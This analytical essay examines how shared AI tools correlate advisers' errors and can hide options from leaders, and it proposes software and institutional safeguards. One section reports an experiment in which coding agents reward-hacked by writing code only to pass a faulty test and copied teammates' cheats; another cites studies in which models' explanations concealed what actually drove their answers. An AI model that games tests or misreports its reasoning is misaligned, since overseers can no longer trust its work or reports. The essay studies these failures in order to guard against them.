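$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

With $m$ independent advisers it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of advisers:

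$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five advisers with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, about 1.7 here. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the same formula to votes among AI models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges.

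A leader can use the formula to decide how much weight to give five advisers who agree. The calculation for parallel screens is better for predicting whether one of the five will come up with a missing option, since an option needs only one sponsor.

### How often AI models fail together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $\rho$ directly. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

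A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently, even allowing for some questions being harder than others.

Errors overlapped almost as much between models from different developers as between models from the same developer. The three most correlated pairs each combined two companies' models, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated, so buying from several vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46.

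Panels of ten people did better, counting as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. But Kohli built these panels by drawing people's answers at random for each item. Officers who trained together and work for the same general are probably less independent than the people on those panels.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found more overlap when models made rough numerical estimates, a task that resembles some staff work. Errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. The correlation between two answers from the same model was 0.91. By the formula, asking one model 30 times is equivalent to getting about 1.1 independent answers.

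The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models and instead measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Kim and colleagues' 60% can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula for effective advisers, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas $\rho$ also reflects how often one model is wrong and the other right. On yes-or-no questions, for example, two wrong models always give the same answer, so this measure would be 100% even if their errors were independent and $\rho$ were zero.

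Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Today's models are much better than the ones in these studies and make fewer mistakes, but if this pattern holds, a second model will be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

A simulation in the same study closely resembles the problem of lost options. Up to 20 firms used AI models to rank applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Shared error explains only part of the difference, because some of those applicants were probably unsuitable and 20 good recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not count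 on another model to rank them higher.

Some pairs of models overlap more than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers take up less space when compressed together. They then ran the models on ten unrelated tests. After a correction for chance, shared failures were about half as common among the least similar pairs as among the most similar pairs, but still above chance.

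Models whose answers differed more in meaning did not tend to share fewer failures. Two departments' papers could therefore reach different conclusions and still come from models that tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote throws away

A leader's staff may merge several AI answers into one before anybody senior sees them, and this can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

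The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because with four possible answers per question, 15 people guessing at random would include a correct guess 98.7% of the time. Comparing the vote with the best model is more informative. The best model got about 276 questions right and the vote about 257, so on at least 19 questions the majority outvoted the best model when it was right.

Voting can work well even among correlated models. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains that the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. In the Colombian test, however, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Neither this figure nor Kim and colleagues' 60% is a value of $\rho$.

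People usually don't know in advance which model is best or when a minority is right, so they can't simply follow the best model. But a staff that reports only the majority's answer removes any chance of finding out. The loss could be worse for courses of action than for legal questions, because several options may be good and a merged answer keeps only one.

Agreement still makes an answer more likely to be correct. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when they disagreed. But their 9% error rate when unanimous is far above the about 0.02% that independent judges would have had.

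Agreement between repeated answers from one model can mislead even more. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard for it. Still, if five officers ask the same chatbot the same question and get the same answer, the last four answers add little evidence that it is right.

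### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Unlike legal questions, which have a right answer, requests for new options have many possible answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models give similar answers to these open-ended requests too. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. They warned that combining models might not produce real diversity.

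In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged these findings in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest included many rare ideas, such as comparing it to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a fire or a glacier. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

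A more general objection to the similarity scores is that answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original study had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether human answers would have scored much lower.

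Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether the Hivemind is real. Pairs in the original data passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as the team's own pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

Their correction matters for staff work because a rare idea is easier to recover than one the models never produce. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. But an office that asks once and takes the first answer will usually get the river metaphor. If two offices each drew one answer at random from Schaeffer and colleagues' collection, both would get a river about 65% of the time. Metaphors are very different from military plans, so the share for a real policy question could be much higher or lower.

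### Agents that copy one another

The models discussed so far answered separately. AI agents that work as a team can also read one another's work, which gives errors another way to spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or break the instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

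Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

Rejecting cheats helped, but it did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. The agents may have learned from the record how to cheat as well as that cheating was unacceptable, since the cheat was the only code they saw that passed the test.

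Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Dissent greatly reduced cheating. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest warning, and 2 did after two. But a warning did much less when the record showed that the group had accepted the cheat, and 82% then cheated anyway. This resembles George's worry about advisers who agree too early.

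The results depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Vaid's experiments are therefore good evidence that agents that share a record are not independent, but they don't show that planning agents lose options. Planning agents could lose options if, for example, one assumed that an ally would allow the use of its airfields and the others built their plans on the same assumption. A commander who saw five plans would have no independent check on that assumption.

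### How rival offices could weaken

Departments can lose their independence even if they use different models. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing complete systems, including each model's instructions, memory and tools, rather than models alone. By that standard, two offices that buy from different vendors but share a template and an intelligence summary are less separate than they seem. If the summary leaves out a ceasefire offer, neither model can build a plan around it. Human staffs have always had this problem with shared sources, but it gets worse if AI summaries replace the separate reading that officers used to do.

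Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, warns in *Automating the Action Officer* that uneven automation could also leave staffs "desynchronized", with teams that depend on one another working at very different speeds. Canter expects unclassified work to pull ahead of classified work and work between agencies, because classified networks are harder to connect to AI tools.

This could favour some options over others, although Canter doesn't make that argument. An office that works from public sources might circulate a plan within an hour, while a rival plan that depends on secret intelligence takes two days. If the decision is due tomorrow, the rival plan will arrive too late. Even with more time, the first draft may shape the discussion, as the computer's early suggestion seems to have done for the airline pilots.

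AI could also decide which offices take part. Canter describes a tool that detects when delay would do more harm than incomplete consultation, and then cuts offices out of the process. He thinks this would sometimes be worthwhile, but acknowledges the political danger and the risk of "homogenized thought". He would leave such choices to software that follows explicit rules written by people.

The same kind of tool could bring offices into a decision by alerting everyone with a stake in it while they still have time to object. Canter thinks AI would be better than people at sending tasks to the right office. He cites an assignment that reached him weeks late, after several offices had received it by mistake.

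Smaller staffs are another possible cause. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that AI should shrink the part of a military headquarters that produces information, but warns that cutting too many people creates single points of failure. Its main concern is a headquarters that loses an officer or a network link in combat. A smaller staff would also be less likely to notice what a summary left out, as with the 20-person targeting cell that used Maven.

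Offices may also have less reason to prepare rival papers if those papers now repeat most of what the leader has already read. Suppose a rival paper used to take ten days of staff time and had a 20% chance of changing the decision, which is an average of 50 days per changed decision. With AI, the paper takes two days. If repetition cuts its chance of changing the decision to 2%, the average doubles to 100 days. If the chance falls only to 10%, the average drops to 20 days, and the office should write more rival papers than before.

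These effects are plausible but still predictions. Canter complains that Pentagon staff officers still do essentially the same work they did in 1956. None of these accounts includes a count of rival papers before and after an office adopted AI, or a case in which a shared tool made two departments miss the same option.

### AI as an extra channel

AI could also make advice more diverse by making advisers' resources more equal, as George wanted. A small office that lacked the analysts to cost its own proposal can now produce a credible draft in an afternoon. Canter cites research showing that AI improves efficiency most among less skilled and less experienced employees. If that holds for whole offices, AI should narrow the gap between rich and poor departments.

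Leaders can also consult AI directly, without going through their staffs. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should do the complete opposite. A leader who asks the second question is looking for options that a staff might leave out, though some Swedish critics objected that voters hadn't elected a chatbot. His spokesman said he didn't give the chatbots sensitive information.

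A second opinion doesn't have to be very good to be useful. Suppose, as before, that the staff passes 70% of good options, and that a chatbot alone would raise only 40%. If their errors are independent, the staff or the chatbot will raise a good option 82% of the time. Adding a second office as good as the first gives only 78% if the two offices' verdicts have a correlation of 0.6. But if the chatbot raises only options that the staff would have raised anyway, the figure stays at 70%.

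How well this works depends on how much a chatbot's errors overlap with a human staff's. The studies of correlated error mainly compared models with one another, so they don't show how large that overlap is. It is probably smaller if the staff work without AI, and larger if they drafted their paper with the same chatbot the leader consults.

Cartwright also volunteered his plan, whereas Kristersson's chatbots could only respond to his questions. Without secret information, they might have left out the most important options.

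### When each effect should win

The same AI tool can make one pair of offices worse at getting good options to the leader and another pair better. Suppose each office passes 80% of good options after adopting the tool, and the correlation between the two offices' verdicts rises from 0 to 0.6. The figures below show how often a good option reaches the leader through at least one office.

| Offices before AI | Without AI | With the same AI |
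|---|---|---|
| Two strong offices, each passing 70% | 91% | 86% |
| One strong office passing 70%, one weak office passing 20% | 76% | 86% |

When both offices are strong, the tool makes each better at its job but makes the leader more likely to miss a good option. To keep the original 91%, the tool would have to raise each office's figure to about 86%. When one office is strong and the other weak, the weak office's improvement outweighs the loss of independence. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely to hold more widely because a weak office has little independent advice to lose.

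Shared AI should therefore do the most damage where several capable departments used to gather their own evidence and now draft from a common summary. The damage is worse when a tight deadline leaves the departments less time to add what the summary missed, or when a coordinator merges their papers before the leader sees them.

AI should help most where a leader used to depend on one staff, or where rival advisers were too weak to prepare a serious alternative. A company director with no staff may gain a lot from a chatbot, even if the finance team uses the same one. This is particularly true if she gives it a division's own sales figures and the finance team's paper contains only the company total.

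## Software and workflow designs that keep alternatives visible

When offices share a model and an intelligence summary, an option can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. Changes to the software, or to the order in which staff use it, could bring some of these options back. Researchers have tested several such changes, but nearly always on people choosing from a list someone else wrote. The tests therefore measure how people choose more than which options reach them.

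### Writing options before the AI does

Staff officers can write down their own options before they see the AI's, because a fluent AI draft can stop people from looking for more. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people stop and think at the moment of decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

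Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a swap. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. These questions are unusually close to the problem of lost options, because the AI's list omitted the best candidate while the photograph still showed it.

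Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI had missed it | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

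Forcing reversed a little under half of the loss caused by the AI's omissions, without making people less accurate overall. But the three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which suggests that user ratings are a poor way to choose between designs.

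Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, 240 trainee teachers responded to classroom scenarios, and half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. Trainees who judged each scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation were less susceptible to the misleading ones. They also had a review stage that the others lacked, so the order may not explain the whole difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

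In a trial with clinicians, judging first may have led to lower scores than seeing the AI's opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without AI. The 3-point gap could have been chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually wise.

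This objection is weaker against writing options first than against diagnosing first, because a list of options can include both the staff's ideas and the AI's, while a final diagnosis can't follow two conflicting opinions. It helps to keep the staff's ideas as they first wrote them. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas became less varied after they refined them with an AI that made suggestions or led the exchange.

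The main drawback of having staff list their own options is the time it takes. The exercise becomes a formality if a busy officer writes one token plan or asks a chatbot for it. A leader can check for this by asking how many of the options in recent briefings came from the staff's lists. If none did for months, either the staff's ideas were worse or nobody took the exercise seriously.

### Separate lists, shown side by side

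A headquarters can also have two teams generate options separately and show the leader both lists without merging them. This protects both how options are generated and how they are presented. Since different models' errors overlap, the teams should also have different data and briefs. One might work from embassy reports and look for the cheapest way to end a crisis, while the other works from military intelligence and looks for the fastest. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, which used ten AI characters, suggests that different briefs can help even if both teams use the same model.

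Denzel writes that the planners at US Forces Japan mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside Maven and experimented with other companies' models through a service called Ask Sage. He doesn't say whether the models' frameworks failed in different places, which would have been useful to test.

Better evidence supports leaving the lists unmerged. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and answered again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one.

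When participants started with the right answer and all three advisers were wrong, they kept their answer between 21% and 42% of the time, depending on the task. When two advisers were wrong and one dissented, participants kept it between 60% and 75% of the time, but a majority vote would have hidden that dissent.

Advice from five advisers no longer made people more accurate when the advisers split three to two. A leader who receives five conflicting lists could be just as confused, and the duplicated work costs money. Separate lists are also easy to undermine. A coordinator may edit out their differences the night before the meeting, or both teams may start from the same template and summary.

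### A minimum number of distinct options

A rule that every short list must contain, say, three distinct options helps keep alternatives from being lost during filtering. US joint doctrine already expects courses of action to be distinguishable from one another, but a staff can meet that requirement in name only by submitting three versions of one attack. Software could flag this if the staff agreed on how to measure distinctness.

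Researchers usually convert each text into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the numbers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* did this for 200 human and 200 AI-generated ideas. It also had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas, to check whether the differences came from the ideas or only from the wording. A staff using this method would also need to check whether its options differ in substance or only in wording.

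For plans, it is probably better to compare the decisions they contain. Suppose the staff describes each plan by $k$ decisions, such as who acts, what they do, where, when and what they give up. The distinctness of a list is then the share of decisions that differ between its two most similar plans:

$$D=\min_{a\neq b}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_j\neq b_j]$$

The sum counts the decisions on which plans $a$ and $b$ differ. If two plans for a naval escort differ only in where the ships sail, $D$ is one fifth, or 0.2. Adding surrender as a third option raises the average difference between pairs to 0.73, but the minimum stays at 0.2. The minimum is therefore harder to game than the average.

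A rule requiring a minimum difference between options can still be gamed. Kissinger's joke menu of nuclear war, present policy and surrender would score very well because its options are so far apart. The rule therefore needs a second condition, such as having someone outside the drafting team judge each option workable. Even with that condition, it wastes time when only one sensible option exists. The evidence for such a rule is also indirect. Telling a model to be different makes its ideas more varied, but that doesn't show that a leader ends up with a better option.

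### A log of rejected options

Software can easily record every option it drops, along with the step that removed it, the criterion it failed and what would have to change for it to pass. This log guards against bad filtering only if somebody reads it. The reader should come from outside the team that runs the pipeline, because a team that chose a bad criterion will probably find its results reasonable.

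CSET recommends that military units appoint a responsible AI officer to document the system's flaws and users' mistakes, and to report incidents to a higher authority, much as the services already handle accidents. But people can only report what they notice, and they may never notice a wrongly dropped option. To find such errors, an outside reader would have to review a random sample of all rejected options.

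Reviewing a random sample of rejected options usually exposes a faulty filter but rarely recovers a particular option. Suppose a system rejects 1,000 options a month, 10% of them wrongly, and a reviewer reads 30. The sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake, but only a 3% chance of including any given option. By the time the reviewer finds a pattern, the leader has probably made the decision.

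The reasons in the log may also be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it reported doing so in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Current models may behave differently, but a model's own log is weak evidence of why it dropped an option.

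An outside reviewer can test a stated reason by changing one fact and running the filter again. If the logged reason for dropping an airlift is its cost, the reviewer can lower the cost to an acceptable figure. If the filter still drops the airlift, cost wasn't the only reason. The reviewer should repeat this several times, since a model's answers vary.

These tests are the expensive part of keeping a log because they require skilled people. Without the tests, the log can easily fill with stock phrases such as "not feasible", and the reviewer's monthly signature will mean very little.

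### Labels that show where an option came from

Each option presented to a leader can carry a label that names the office, the model and the main sources behind it. If the labels show that three options all came from one model and one summary, the leader knows not to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

An experiment on hidden authorship suggests such labels matter. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and a "junior" who leaned towards a different choice. In one version, an AI raised its own objections to the majority's view. In another, the junior could also privately send the AI objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

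The relay was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it, giving an average safety rating of 3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A label such as "raised by a member of the staff" might have made the seniors take the objections more seriously, although in a group of four they could have guessed who had raised them.

Labels can also cause bias. In the shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues, endorsements strongly influenced AI models. An AI filter should therefore score the options without seeing the labels, though the leader should see them. But labels will lose their value if every option ends up marked "staff, AI-assisted". Recording who first had the idea and what that person had read would be more useful.

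### A language model as devil's advocate

A language model can also argue against a plan while people review it, without the career risk a human devil's advocate would face. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 120 small groups that used a fallible AI model to help predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. GPT-3.5 argued against the AI model's prediction in some groups and against the majority's view in others. It either asked critical questions at the start or kept responding throughout.

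Only one of the four designs made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. In that design, GPT-3.5 challenged the AI model's prediction and kept responding. The effect was small and only just significant ($p = 0.047$), and with four designs tested, it could easily be due to chance. None of the designs significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI model when it was wrong.

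The most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' contributions. Some people stopped listening when the devil's advocate repeated itself, including one who wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

Lee and colleagues found that an AI that raised its own objections made juniors more satisfied with the discussion but hardly changed the final decisions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) suggests that too many objections could overload a group until it stops using the tool. That is still a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the behavior of the groups that stopped paying attention to GPT-3.5.

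A newer experiment gave the AI a broader role and had much better results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group had to pool them to identify the best candidate. With GPT-5 as a facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without AI, although GPT-5 didn't know the candidates' ratings in advance.

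GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate when a group agreed too quickly. The experiment can't show which of these helped. Encouraging quiet members seems particularly relevant to lost options, because an officer who knows of an unlisted option is like a member with a private fact. But when GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI.

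An AI devil's advocate that sees only the short list can criticise those plans and suggest alternatives from general knowledge. Giving it the log of rejected options also lets it argue for a particular one.

### Talbert's three safeguards

Talbert proposes three safeguards for people who approve strikes on targets that an AI system has found. They mainly protect the reviewing step:

- The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike.
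- The system should hide its confidence in a recommendation until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.
- The person authorising the strike should explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and should pause if they can't.

Separating the two roles takes more people and adds delay. The roles are often already separate in US practice, and Talbert suggests that small units could use a short break or a second check.

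Hiding confidence has a different drawback, since the number can be useful. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. In the experiment with meals, when the AI was uncertain, showing its confidence made no significant difference. Talbert's version is a reasonable compromise because the analyst eventually sees the number.

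Talbert also wants challenging a target to be as easy as approving it. If challenging a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will mostly approve. This fits five studies that *AI Watchdog* summarises, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

Talbert acknowledges that the safeguards may be impractical in small units, or in missile defence, where people have only seconds. Talbert also warns that people under pressure will find workarounds, and that "ritualized compliance can hollow out the very judgment" the rules are supposed to protect. A one-sentence rationale is especially easy to copy from the previous strike.

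Talbert expects any interface to fail if commanders reward only speed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offers some support for this, finding that changing people's incentives significantly reduced their overreliance on AI advice.

The most serious limit is that all three safeguards apply only to what the system has already shown. Talbert warns that "no amount of downstream friction can fully prevent the triage trap" unless doctrine also requires the system to show alternatives.

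### Twelve options cut to three

An invented example shows how much these designs differ. A country's patrol boats are blockading an ally's island, which has enough food for 30 days. An AI staff system compiles twelve options, some submitted by offices and some it generated itself. It ranks six versions of a naval escort for supply ships highest, followed by a strike on the boats, an airlift, sanctions, a convoy of ships from a neutral country, talks, and waiting. The leader sees the top three, which are all escorts.

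Three good options are missing:

- The neutral convoy would take ten days. The filter marked it down as too slow, although the island has food for 30.
- The log says that the airlift cost too much. In fact, the filter marked it down because it came from a junior office.
- A deal on fishing rights was never among the twelve. An embassy officer knows that the blockade began as a fishing dispute, but nobody asked.

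The table shows what each design would recover if it were the only change.

| Design | Neutral convoy | Airlift | Fishing deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write options first | No, if the same filter ranks them | No, if the same filter ranks them | Enters the pipeline if the embassy takes part, but may not survive the filter |
| Separate lists, unmerged | Yes, if another team allows more time | Yes, if another team proposes it | Yes, if a team reads the embassy's reports |
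| At least three distinct options | No, the strike and the airlift rank higher | Yes | No |
| Log, with three of nine rejections sampled | One chance in three | One chance in three, if the reviewer tests the stated reason | No |
| Labels | No, but they reveal that one system chose all three | No | No |
| AI devil's advocate | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| Finder and approver separate | No | No | No |
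| Confidence hidden at first | No | No | No |
| One-sentence rationale | Perhaps, if writing it exposes the needless hurry | No | No |

Having staff write options first does little to keep alternatives visible, because the same filter can remove their ideas as easily as the AI's. At least one option from each office's own list would have to reach the leader unfiltered.

Sampling is also unnecessary with so few options. The nine rejected ones would fit on one page, with a line each for the option and the reason. A leader could read it in about a minute and might well ask why ten days is too slow for an island with a month's food. The airlift would at least be visible again, even with the wrong reason beside it. The fishing deal would get onto the list only if somebody asked the embassy before the software started ranking.

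## Offices, dissent rights and purchasing rules that keep channels independent

An embassy officer may know that a blockade began as a fishing dispute, but can get that fact to the leader only if somebody asks or the officer has a route that the staff can't close. Governments have tried to create such routes by passing laws, funding rival offices and appointing people to disagree. In the best-known cases, dissent often reached somebody senior but rarely changed the main decision. The US government has begun buying AI from several companies, which protects it against losing a supplier but does much less to diversify advice.

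### Why two advocates can beat one neutral adviser

*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why two partisans can inform a leader better than one neutral adviser. Suppose a leader can expand a programme, close it or leave it alone. There may be a strong case for expansion, for closure, for both or for neither, and finding each case takes work. If only one case turns up, she should act on it. Otherwise she should leave the programme alone.

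A leader can't easily see how hard an adviser searched, so Dewatripont and Tirole assume that the adviser's rewards depend on the leader's decision. If a neutral adviser earns a bonus when his work leads to a change, he has a reason to stop searching once he has a strong case for expansion, because an equally strong case for closure would cancel it out and cost him the bonus.

In a simplified version of the model, each search costs $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$, and the bonus is $w$. Searching one side earns the bonus with probability $x$. Searching both sides earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability $2x(1-x)$. The neutral adviser will therefore do the second search only if

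$$x(1-2x)\,w \ge K$$

Now suppose two advocates each search one side and earn the bonus when their own side wins. Each will search if

$$x(1-x)\,w \ge K$$

If $x$ is 0.4, the neutral adviser needs a bonus of $12.5K$ and earns it 48% of the time, so a full search costs the leader $6K$ on average. Each advocate needs about $4.2K$ and earns it 24% of the time, so the two together cost $2K$ on average. If $x$ is 0.5 or more, no bonus of this kind will make the neutral adviser search both sides.

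The neutral adviser also has a motive to hide evidence, because if he finds both cases, he can still earn the bonus by suppressing one. An advocate might hide inconvenient facts too, but the opposing advocate is looking for them.

These results hold only if the leader can check the evidence and the advocates are similarly able to find it. They also assume that the leader can't reward the search itself, which may not be true for software, because an organisation can tell an AI system to research both sides and then inspect what it did. Even so, a vendor that trains a model based on which advice users accept could create an incentive much like the bonus.

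In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan dropped the assumption that evidence can be checked. In their model, two advisers know all the facts but can shade what they tell the leader, who hears from one and then the other. If both want to push her in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. If they want to push her in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and allowing a rebuttal can lead them to reveal the whole truth.

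Two AI systems whose vendors trained them towards similar answers resemble Krishna and Morgan's advisers with the same bias. The comparison is loose, because those advisers mislead on purpose and already know all the relevant facts. In real organisations, a second adviser with the same bias may still know something the first doesn't.

### The Joint Chiefs' right to disagree

Before 1986, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who include the heads of the US armed services, advised the president mainly as a group. This encouraged vague papers that every service could accept. The Goldwater-Nichols Act made the chairman the president's principal military adviser, which solved that problem but could have turned the chairman into a gatekeeper.

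Under section 151 of Title 10 of the US Code, any member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can give the chairman a dissenting or additional opinion, and the chairman must present it at the same time as his own advice. Because a single member can dissent, the other chiefs can't block a dissenting option by refusing to support it. The president can also ask any member for advice directly.

The right to dissent has two practical limits. A member has to know what the chairman plans to recommend, and the chairman must set procedures to keep dissenting opinions from unduly delaying his own advice. If an AI staff system drafts the chairman's advice in an hour, a service chief may have the right to object but too little time to prepare an alternative.

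Military advice is mostly confidential, so outsiders can't count how often members have used this right. In one clear case, the chiefs told President George W. Bush in December 2006 that they were worried about the strain of sending more troops to Iraq for the "surge". Bush sent the troops anyway, but in response he also agreed to enlarge the Army and Marine Corps.

The 2009 debate over Afghanistan shows how much the use of a right to dissent depends on the individual. As vice chairman, General Cartwright belonged to the Joint Chiefs, so he had a legal right to have his smaller plan presented alongside the chairman's advice. By Woodward's account, he still had to defy the chairman to get it to the White House. The law gave Cartwright a good argument for speaking up, but a more cautious officer might have kept quiet.

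### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) is a small office with its own analysts. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, in which most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. INR dissented in writing, arguing that the evidence did not amount to a "compelling case". It also doubted that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and found claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

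INR was right about the nuclear programme, and its dissent appeared in the estimate beside the main judgements. But the estimate was about 90 pages long, and a White House official said in 2003 that Bush had not read all of it. Murray Waas reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that a one-page summary for Bush mentioned the disagreement about the tubes. If so, Bush knew that experts disagreed but perhaps not how strong their reasons were. The public version of the estimate left out INR's dissent.

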